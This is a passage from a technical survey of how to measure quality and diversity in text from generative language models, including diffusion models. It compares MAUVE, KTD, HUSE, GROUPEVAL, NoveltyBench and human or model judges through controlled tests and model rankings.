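The constant c sets the scale. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), a longer study of the measure, uses c = 5 for the clustering version. A score of 1 means the two sets of shares are identical.

With only two clusters, sport and weather, and real text split evenly between them, the scores before any smoothing would be:

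| Generator | Sport | Weather | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Lopsided | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Sport only | 1.00 | 0 | 0.28 |

Moderate imbalance lowers the score only slightly. A generator that writes three sports reports for every weather report loses 0.06. Two collections with no cluster in common score 1/252, or about 0.004, the lowest possible value when c is 5.

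Pillutla and colleagues show that generative perplexity corresponds to a single point inside the region under the curve, so it cannot capture the trade-off between the two errors. They tested MAUVE on 5,000 prompt continuations per model. For Grover, a news model, the curves showed that nucleus sampling produced slightly less implausible text than unrestricted sampling but covered human text less well.

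### Kernel Text Discrepancy

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, a benchmark for continuous diffusion language models, proposed Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD), which needs no clusters. It measures how similar individual texts are to one another, within each collection and between the two:

KTD = average similarity of two real texts + average similarity of two generated texts − 2 × average similarity of a real and a generated text

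The averages within a collection leave out each text's comparison with itself. If the generator matches real text, all three averages are equal and KTD is about 0. Chance can make the estimate slightly negative.

To compare two texts, the program runs each through GPT-2 large, which produces 1,280 numbers for every token. It projects these onto 128 fixed random directions, so each direction gives one number per token. It then sorts the numbers for each direction and averages them in 64 equal groups, which gives 8,192 values that describe the range of tokens in the text. The program also uses the network's output at the last token, which reflects the text's order. In the squared distance between the texts, the 8,192 values have a weight of 3/4 and the last-token output has a weight of 1/4.

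The distance d between two texts is then converted to a similarity of exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is half the median distance between texts in a separate real collection. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and two texts at the median distance have a similarity of e⁻² ≈ 0.135. If real texts average 0.135 with one another, and a generator repeats a single text that also averages 0.135 with real ones, its KTD is 0.135 + 1 − 0.27 = 0.865. Repetition raises the KTD because it pushes the average similarity among generated texts, the second term, to 1.

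### Controlled damage

To test the measures without training a model, Jiang and colleagues altered real texts from OpenWebText. Each collection contained 1,024 texts of 1,024 tokens:

| Collection | Generative perplexity | Within-text entropy | MAUVE | KTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 14.91 | 5.436 | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| One passage copied 1,024 times | 6.43 | 5.735 | 0.004 | 1.020 |
| One article with names and numbers changed | 5.54 | 5.242 | 0.004 | 0.939 |
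| Different passages, each repeated within its text | 4.62 | 5.263 | 0.052 | 0.246 |
| Unrelated predictable passages joined together | 11.42 | 5.584 | 0.826 | 0.043 |
| Mixture of repetitive and randomly joined texts | 11.37 | 5.441 | 0.639 | 0.029 |

Copying one passage improves both conventional scores, perplexity and entropy, but MAUVE drops to its minimum, 0.004, and KTD rises above 1. MAUVE is also 0.004 for the lightly edited article, which a count of exact duplicates would miss. Jiang and colleagues chose the passage for its low perplexity and high entropy, so the result shows how badly those two scores can fail, not what usually happens when a model collapses.

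The measures penalize the joined passages less, which jump between subjects such as Android development and professional football. Their MAUVE of 0.826 is higher than many trained diffusion models achieve. MAUVE and KTD both penalize collapse, but they rank the milder faults in the last two rows differently. The mixture scores worse on MAUVE, and the joined passages score worse on KTD.

A separate test used 512 texts of only 128 tokens, with results averaged over three sets of data:

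| Collection | Generative perplexity | Within-text entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 25.96 | 4.275 | 0.960 |
| 256 texts printed twice | 25.94 | 4.274 | 0.887 |
| 64 texts printed eight times | 25.69 | 4.273 | 0.057 |
| 13 tokens in the middle replaced from another text | 44.25 | 4.312 | 0.958 |
| Four blocks of each text reordered | 49.65 | 4.277 | 0.954 |
| Every space doubled | 14.31 | 3.185 | 0.073 |

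Including each of 256 texts twice lowers MAUVE by only 0.073, although half the outputs are duplicates. Including each of 64 texts eight times lowers it by 0.903. Perplexity and entropy hardly change in either case. MAUVE therefore detects severe collapse much better than partial collapse, and it does not fall in proportion to the number of distinct texts.

The cluster count probably explains the sudden drop. When one text appears eight times, k-means is likely to give it a cluster of its own, which contains no real text. The default setting created 51 clusters, enough for most of the 64 texts. On one of the three sets of data, Jiang and colleagues scored the 64 texts with other cluster counts and got 0.680 with 16 clusters, 0.204 with 32 and 0.018 with 64. The score for real text fell much less, from 0.995 to 0.931. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* had found clustering fairly robust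 to the number of clusters, at least compared with how other estimation methods respond to their settings, but that robustness evidently doesn't extend to small collections with many duplicates.

The foreign splice damages every text and raises perplexity by 70%, but MAUVE changes by only 0.002, less than it varies between sets of data. By default, MAUVE uses GPT-2's features at the last token, which apparently retain little information about the 13 spliced tokens in the middle. Doubling the spaces leaves every word intact, yet MAUVE falls almost as far as it does for 64 repeated texts. A low MAUVE score can therefore come from a formatting difference that a reader would barely notice.

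Averaging the features over all tokens, instead of using only the last token's, can change the result greatly. Jiang and colleagues selected a quarter of the real texts, choosing ones whose averaged features pointed in a similar direction. This narrow selection scored 0.956 on MAUVE with last-token features and 0.430 with averaged ones. Selecting the texts by their averaged features made the difference larger than it would usually be.

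### Re-ranking the trained models

Franca and Tong applied six comparisons of whole collections to 12 trained models and their four training-free samplers, with 1,024 texts from each. Besides MAUVE and a Fréchet distance on GPT-2 large features, they used:

- Gradient Moment, which compares how real and generated texts would change GPT-2's parameters on average if it trained on them.
- Energy distance, which compares hand-built features of how texts refer to people and things and how they are organised.
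- Maximum mean discrepancy, the type of calculation behind KTD, here on runs of three to five characters.
- Jeffreys coding divergence (JCD), which trains one compression program on real texts and another on generated ones. It then counts the extra bits per byte when each program compresses new texts from the other source.

They ranked the 16 generators on each measure and averaged the six ranks. These are eight of the trained models, with higher values better for MAUVE and lower values better in the other columns:

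| Model | Generative perplexity | MAUVE | Fréchet distance | Energy distance | JCD | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 35.3 | 0.925 | 372.2 | 0.411 | 0.113 | 2.58 |
| RePlaid | 70.6 | 0.871 | 368.8 | 0.393 | 0.136 | 2.83 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 0.896 | 396.9 | 0.433 | 0.080 | 4.00 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 0.827 | 372.2 | 0.810 | 0.117 | 5.08 |
| LangFlow | 37.0 | 0.818 | 371.9 | 0.213 | 0.179 | 5.17 |
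| ELF-M | 22.0 | 0.862 | 384.0 | 0.859 | 0.115 | 5.67 |
| Duo | 90.8 | 0.609 | 371.5 | 0.790 | 0.140 | 6.00 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 0.307 | 716.3 | 2.393 | 0.456 | 12.00 |

Of the 12 trained models, CoBit-M has the best perplexity but the worst mean rank. It comes last among them on four of the six measures, so its low position doesn't depend on one unusual choice of features. MDLM has the worst perplexity but a mean rank of 5.08. All four training-free samplers rank below every trained model.

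The best model depends on the measure. The autoregressive model is best on MAUVE, Plaid on Gradient Moment and JCD, LangFlow on energy distance, and RePlaid on Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy.

Using more computation can widen the gap between what perplexity and energy distance indicate. As Franca and Tong increased the number of generation steps for CoBit-M and ELF-B, perplexity fell below that of real text while energy distance got worse. CoBit-M's texts became more similar to one another, and individual ELF-B texts became more repetitive.

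The bottom of this ranking is more reliable than the top. Five trained models have Fréchet distances between 371.5 and 372.2, a range of 0.2%, yet only some of them are ranked as tied. The reference texts score exactly 0, presumably because Franca and Tong compared them with themselves. A fresh sample of real text would score above 0 by chance, perhaps far above it, since 1,024 texts are too few to estimate the spread of 1,280 features well. Without a score for such a sample, it is hard to tell how much of a distance of 370 is due to the model rather than the small sample. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring one real sample against another.

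### One number or several

A single number is convenient because researchers can use it to tune a model, plot its training and rank it against others. But when Semeniuta and colleagues tuned GANs with the Fréchet distance, the best results came from the lowest learning rates, which left the original maximum-likelihood model almost unchanged. Human ratings slightly favoured one of the GANs over that model, so a different measure could have led to a different choice.

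The number also depends on which embedding network produces the features. In a separate experiment, Franca and Tong combined five networks with four distances: MAUVE, Fréchet, energy and maximum mean discrepancy. For a given network, the four distances ranked the generators almost identically (average rank correlation 0.97), but changing the network moved ELF-M from second place to ninth. A report that already includes one distance on GPT-2 features therefore gains a lot from a second measure with different features and little from more distances on the same ones.

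Two metrics can disagree even when they use the same network, if researchers process its features differently. In the main comparison, Duo ranks second on Fréchet distance and eighth on MAUVE, although both metrics use GPT-2 large. The experiment with five networks applied the same processing to all the features first.

MAUVE also depends on sample size. With 128 texts instead of 1,024, every model in Franca and Tong's comparison scored higher, and the gap between the best and worst OpenWebText models shrank from 0.62 to 0.36. Duo would have ranked fourth instead of eighth. MAUVE scores from papers with different sample sizes are therefore not comparable. Scores at different sampling settings are not comparable either. ELF-M scored 0.862 at 64 steps in Franca and Tong's tests, while Jiang and colleagues measured 0.006 for an ELF model at 1,024 steps.

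Rare failures are harder to catch with any single distance. If a share ε of the outputs is faulty and the rest match real text perfectly, KTD equals ε² times the value for the faulty outputs alone. For example, if 5% of a model's outputs were the copied passage from the controlled test, its KTD would be 0.05² × 1.020 = 0.0026, much better than the 0.017 that Jiang and colleagues measured for an ordinary autoregressive model. Counting duplicates would reveal about 51 identical texts among 1,024. KTD can also miss the absence of a subject that makes up 5% of real text, because that share is squared too.

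Very rare failures may not appear in the sample. A fault that affects one output in a thousand has a 60% chance of being absent from 512 texts, and if it is absent, no calculation on those texts can detect it. Like the reverse language-model score, these distances fail to detect a generator that reproduces its training texts evenly.

Franca and Tong recommend using MAUVE, Gradient Moment, energy distance and JCD together because they use different features. JCD can also be split into its two directions of compression. ELF-M's output takes 0.050 extra bits per byte to compress with the real-text program, while real text takes 0.181 extra bits per byte with ELF-M's program. ELF-M's output therefore looks locally realistic but leaves out some of the variety of real text. The programs use at most 2.5 bytes of context, so this finding applies to spelling and short words, not to subjects or arguments.

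Jiang and colleagues use direct counts alongside KTD, including counts of duplicates, repeated phrases, invalid outputs and important kinds of text. They want researchers to name those kinds before scoring and to base the acceptable changes on the needs of the task. This matters because having several measures gives researchers more freedom to choose a favorable result. With six rankings and four different leaders, they could present any of the four models as the best by choosing the measure after scoring.

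## Human and model judges

Human readers notice nonsense that BLEU and perplexity miss, and large language models can now do much of this judging at lower cost. But a judge who reads texts one at a time or in pairs still grades each output separately, so a generator can get the best possible result by repeating one excellent text.

### Seventy experts and sixty poems

Yu and colleagues mixed 20 real Chinese poems with 20 from SeqGAN and 20 from the maximum-likelihood model, then asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry whether a person or a machine had written each one. A poem earned a point each time an expert judged it to be human work. The average score was 0.4165 for maximum likelihood, 0.5356 for SeqGAN and 0.6011 for the real poems.

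The task was hard, since the experts attributed about 40% of the real poems to a machine. SeqGAN closed about two-thirds of the gap between maximum likelihood and real poetry in the experts' scores, compared with nine-tenths on BLEU-2. The difference between SeqGAN and maximum likelihood had a p-value of 0.0034, so the experts probably found SeqGAN's poems more convincing. But with only 20 poems per source, a different selection could have changed the scores noticeably, and asking more experts about the same poems would not reduce that uncertainty.

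The test could not show whether SeqGAN's poems were varied. If SeqGAN had memorised 20 poems from its training data and produced only those, it would probably have scored about 0.60, the same as real poetry. An expert looking for repeats would probably have found none, because even a generator that can write only 1,000 poems, all equally often, has an 83% chance of producing 20 without a repeat.

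### Comparing texts in pairs

In many studies, a judge sees one text from each of two generators and picks the better one. Franca and Tong point out that the proof for per-output scores also applies to this design, as long as the opponents stay the same. Suppose a generator writes three texts equally often, and they beat the opponents' texts 80%, 60% and 40% of the time. Its win rate is 60%, but would rise to 80% if it wrote only the first text.

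They had four language models judge anonymous pairs of texts from 12 trained generators and their four training-free samplers, then converted the wins into Elo ratings, as in chess. Three of the four judges placed all the training-free samplers below every trained model. The judge Nemotron-3-Ultra put Periodic-400 last, even though this repeated word list has excellent generative perplexity. Good judges are therefore much better than perplexity at rejecting bad text. But Nemotron ranked CoBit-M third among the trained models, although CoBit-M had come last among them in the comparison of whole collections.

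Nine people also made 300 comparisons, reading only the first 35 words of each text. Their ratings agreed fairly well with Nemotron's (rank correlation 0.67) but hardly at all with those of another judge, MiniMax-M3, which often rated both texts as poor. The human sample is small, with about 46 comparisons per source. Two diffusion models, ELF-M and Plaid, got higher human ratings than real text, but ELF-M's lead corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with real text, which could easily be chance. The raters also could not see any repetition after the first 35 words.

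### Adding the generator's own probabilities

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) explain in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* why a more careful reader would not help. Readers know what real text looks like, but not which sentences a generator never produces. To separate real sentences from generated ones, the sensible rule for them is to accept anything that looks real. That rule is wrong half the time against a perfect generator, and equally often against one that repeats a single realistic sentence.

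A classifier could catch the second generator if it knew how probable each sentence was under that generator. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier needs only two numbers for each sentence, its probability in real text and its probability under the generator. It attributes the sentence to whichever source has the higher probability. Their ideal score is twice this classifier's error rate:

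L* = 2 × lowest possible error rate

L* is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no sentence in common. Suppose real text consists of 100 equally common sentences and a generator always prints one of them. The classifier labels that sentence as generated and the other 99 as real. It is wrong only when that repeated sentence comes from real text, which happens 0.5% of the time if half the test sentences are real. L* is therefore 0.01.

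Nobody knows the probability of a sentence in real text, so Hashimoto and colleagues used human ratings instead. Their measure, HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), works as follows:

1. Collect 100 real sentences and 100 generated ones.
2. Ask 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical each sentence is, and average the ratings.
3. Compute each sentence's log-probability under the generator and divide it by the sentence's length.
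4. Plot every sentence using these two numbers, and guess its source from its 16 nearest neighbours.
5. Double the share of wrong guesses.

For short Reddit comments, the average rating correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of the comment's frequency, which supports using ratings in place of probabilities. This check is impossible for longer sentences that occur only once.

HUSE also splits into two parts. HUSE-Q measures quality by repeating the calculation with the human ratings alone. HUSE-D measures diversity as 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q, so it falls when the generator's probabilities make the two sources easier to tell apart. These are some of the results, with higher values better:

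| Task and temperature | HUSE | HUSE-Q (quality) | HUSE-D (diversity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines from articles, 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| News headlines from articles, 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Replies to Reddit comments, 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Replies to Reddit comments, 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| News sentences without a prompt, 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Lowering the temperature made the headlines and replies much more convincing to readers, but it made the models' output as a whole easier to tell from real text. A study that used only human ratings would have reported a large improvement. The unconditional model did very well, with the classifier wrong 43% of the time, but Hashimoto and colleagues did not test it at a lower temperature. Its HUSE-D of slightly more than 1 is due to the small sample.

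HUSE can also detect a generator that memorises its training data, which the reverse language-model score and the distances between collections miss. Such a generator assigns almost no probability to real sentences outside that data, so the classifier can recognise them as real.

HUSE's main drawback is that it needs exact probabilities, which rules out most diffusion models. It is also expensive, with 4,000 ratings for each generator and setting, and tasks where the sources are hard to tell apart may need more. A high score doesn't prove a close match, because a classifier with better information might still separate the two sources.

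### A judge that reads eight texts together

GROUPEVAL, which Amin and colleagues introduced in September 2026, needs only samples. A language model, by default the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, reads eight outputs from one generator in random order without knowing which generator wrote them. It gives each output 0, 1 or 2 points for readability, coherence, substance, and freedom from repetition and other breakdowns. Empty or unintelligible outputs get zero on all four. The quality score, GEQ, rescales the total to a maximum of 10 and averages it over all outputs:

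GEQ = average of (5/4) × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)

The judge also sorts the usable outputs into groups by content. A new topic, purpose, genre or structure starts a new group, but a paraphrase or a change of names doesn't. The diversity score, GED, measures how many groups there are and how evenly the outputs fill them:

GED = 10 × (V/n) × [−Σ pₖ log pₖ] / log n

Here n is the number of outputs, V is the number of usable ones, and pₖ is the share of usable outputs in group k. In these examples, each letter is a kind of content and × is an unusable output:

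| Eight outputs | GED |
|---|---|
| AAAAAAAA | 0 |
| AAAAAAAB | 1.81 |
| AAAABBBB | 3.33 |
| ABCD×××× | 3.33 |
| ABCDEFGH | 10 |

A generator that alternates between two documents can't get a GED above 3.33. Milder collapse is harder to detect. If a generator chooses evenly among 280 unrelated texts, about 90% of its groups of eight outputs contain no repeats, and each of those groups gets a perfect 10. A simple search for duplicates would work better here, since 128 outputs would contain about 29 matching pairs.

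### More variety at lower entropy

Amin and colleagues used GROUPEVAL to test a small change to MDLM, a masked diffusion model. The standard sampler uses a temperature of 1 and 64-bit random numbers. The sharpened sampler uses a temperature of 0.9 and 32-bit numbers, whose rounding limit makes improbable words even rarer. The trained model is the same in both cases. Each cell gives the standard result first and the sharpened result second:

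| Steps | Generative perplexity | Within-text entropy | GEQ | GED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 357.6 → 102.2 | 5.79 → 5.35 | 3.85 → 4.36 | 6.00 → 7.57 |
| 64 | 154.9 → 41.3 | 5.71 → 5.27 | 4.69 → 5.00 | 8.28 → 8.79 |
| 256 | 115.5 → 28.1 | 5.66 → 5.13 | 4.92 → 5.99 | 8.67 → 9.02 |
| 1,024 | 107.1 → 21.8 | 5.63 → 5.01 | 5.15 → 5.47 | 8.07 → 8.75 |

Quality and diversity both rose at every step count in the table, although entropy fell. Diversity rose partly because more of the text was usable. At 16 steps, the share of unusable outputs fell from 13.3% to 6.6%. The usable outputs also became more varied, with the effective number of content groups among eight outputs rising from 4.73 to 5.74.

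With the default judge, only the quality gain at 256 steps is clearly larger than chance. The evidence from five judges is stronger. All five rated the sharpened sampler higher on quality at all four settings, and 13 of the 20 differences were clearly above zero. Diversity rose in 16 of the 20 comparisons. But all five judges scored the same 128 outputs per setting, so they could agree because of a lucky sample. The benefit also disappeared at four steps, where the default judge rated more than half of each sampler's outputs unusable.

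The judges agreed less about diversity than about quality. For the standard sampler at 16 steps, GED was 6.00 with gpt-oss-120b, 8.77 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 1.46 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Diversity scores from different judges therefore cannot be compared. Amin and colleagues have not yet compared the judges' quality grades or content groups with those of human readers.

Sharper sampling can help because a masked diffusion model fills in several positions at once, sampling each token independently. It might complete the name of a city as "New Angeles". Amin and colleagues show the effect with two binary tokens that should agree 70% of the time. With two equal steps, a perfect model reveals both tokens in the same step half of the time, and they then agree only 50% of the time. Otherwise it reveals them one after the other and they agree 70% of the time, so the overall rate is 60%.

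If sharpening raises agreement in the second case to 90%, the overall rate becomes exactly 70%, and the entropy of the output falls from 1.37 to 1.30 nats, which is the entropy of the true distribution. Lower entropy is therefore not always a sign of collapse, because the original sampler may have been too random. We can't tell from this example how much of MDLM's improvement comes from correcting excess randomness.

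### A perplexity lead without better text

Amin and colleagues also compared MDLM with DiDi-Instruct, a later diffusion model whose training was designed to produce good text in few steps. They collected 40 outputs from each model at each setting and scored them with GPT-2 large, another language model (Qwen3-8B) and GROUPEVAL. DiDi-Instruct's perplexity was better by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7, depending on the setting and the scoring model. The table gives GPT-2 large's figures and the judge's scores:

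| Steps | Sampler | DiDi-Instruct's perplexity lead | GEQ, MDLM | GEQ, DiDi-Instruct | GED, MDLM | GED, DiDi-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Standard | 4.58 times | 3.77 | 3.77 | 6.88 | 4.27 |
| 16 | Sharpened | 2.33 times | 4.34 | 3.16 | 6.61 | 1.96 |
| 64 | Standard | 3.78 times | 4.30 | 4.09 | 8.02 | 5.27 |
| 64 | Sharpened | 2.19 times | 4.64 | 4.23 | 9.24 | 7.45 |
| 256 | Standard | 3.49 times | 5.70 | 4.20 | 8.70 | 6.59 |
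| 256 | Sharpened | 1.76 times | 5.41 | 4.69 | 9.27 | 6.23 |
| 1,024 | Standard | 3.31 times | 5.09 | 4.33 | 7.85 | 5.24 |
| 1,024 | Sharpened | 1.48 times | 5.53 | 4.47 | 9.30 | 7.08 |

DiDi-Instruct's large perplexity lead never came with higher judged quality. Amin and colleagues noticed that its outputs often repeat fluent passages, which could explain the lead. It is less certain that MDLM writes better, since only two of its seven quality leads are clearly larger than chance.

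This comparison used only gpt-oss-120b as the judge, but Amin and colleagues also published scores for both models from separate runs with Luna and Terra as judges. Both judges scored MDLM higher on quality in seven of the eight settings and DiDi-Instruct higher in the other, the standard sampler at 16 steps. These runs used different numbers of outputs for the two models, so they are only a rough check.

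Sharpening DiDi-Instruct's sampler roughly halved its perplexity but did not reliably improve its quality. Luna scored the sharpened version clearly lower on quality at 16 and 1,024 steps.

### Distinct answers from prompted models

Chatbots raise a similar problem when a prompt has many good answers. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, collected 1,100 such prompts and drew ten answers to each from 20 models released in 2024 and early 2025. A trained classifier sorts the answers into groups, treating two answers as different if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. The number of groups measures diversity. A second score combines it with quality:

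utility = [(1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ)] × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if the answer differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. The probability p that the user asks for another answer is 0.8. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.24, while a model that gives ten different answers of quality 5 scores 5.

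GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of ten and a utility of 3.27. Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, averaged 6.74 distinct answers, but their low quality reduced its utility to 2.81. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility, at 4.63, with 5.66 distinct answers. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 79% in one place and 71% in another.

To compare the models with people, eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts. Their answers were more varied than repeated samples from three leading models, although people from one institution probably give less varied answers than the general public. When asked for a different answer within the same conversation, the models produced roughly as much variety as the researchers. Users may not always want variety. GPT-4o recommended the same car five times in a row, which may be fine, but its five rolls of an imaginary 20-sided die all fell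 between 13 and 17, which is more clearly a fault.

Separate scores for quality and diversity can again leave a comparison without a winner. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) used *NoveltyBench*'s method to compare two versions of Llama 3. The base model was 3.15 times as diverse as the version trained to be a helpful assistant, but the assistant's answers scored 5.95 times as high on quality.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, avoid this by counting only distinct outputs that are good enough to use. In one experiment, they had models write programs for 108 open-ended tasks and evaluated the programs by running them, without a human or model judge. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input, and two programs counted as the same if all their results matched.

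Suppose a base model and a model trained on human preferences each write 100 programs. The base model writes 20 valid programs, of which 18 are distinct, and the trained model writes 80, of which 40 are distinct. The trained model's valid programs are more repetitive, but it gives the user more than twice as many distinct ones. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in real models, where training on human preferences made the valid programs less varied but increased their number enough that the total number of distinct valid programs rose.
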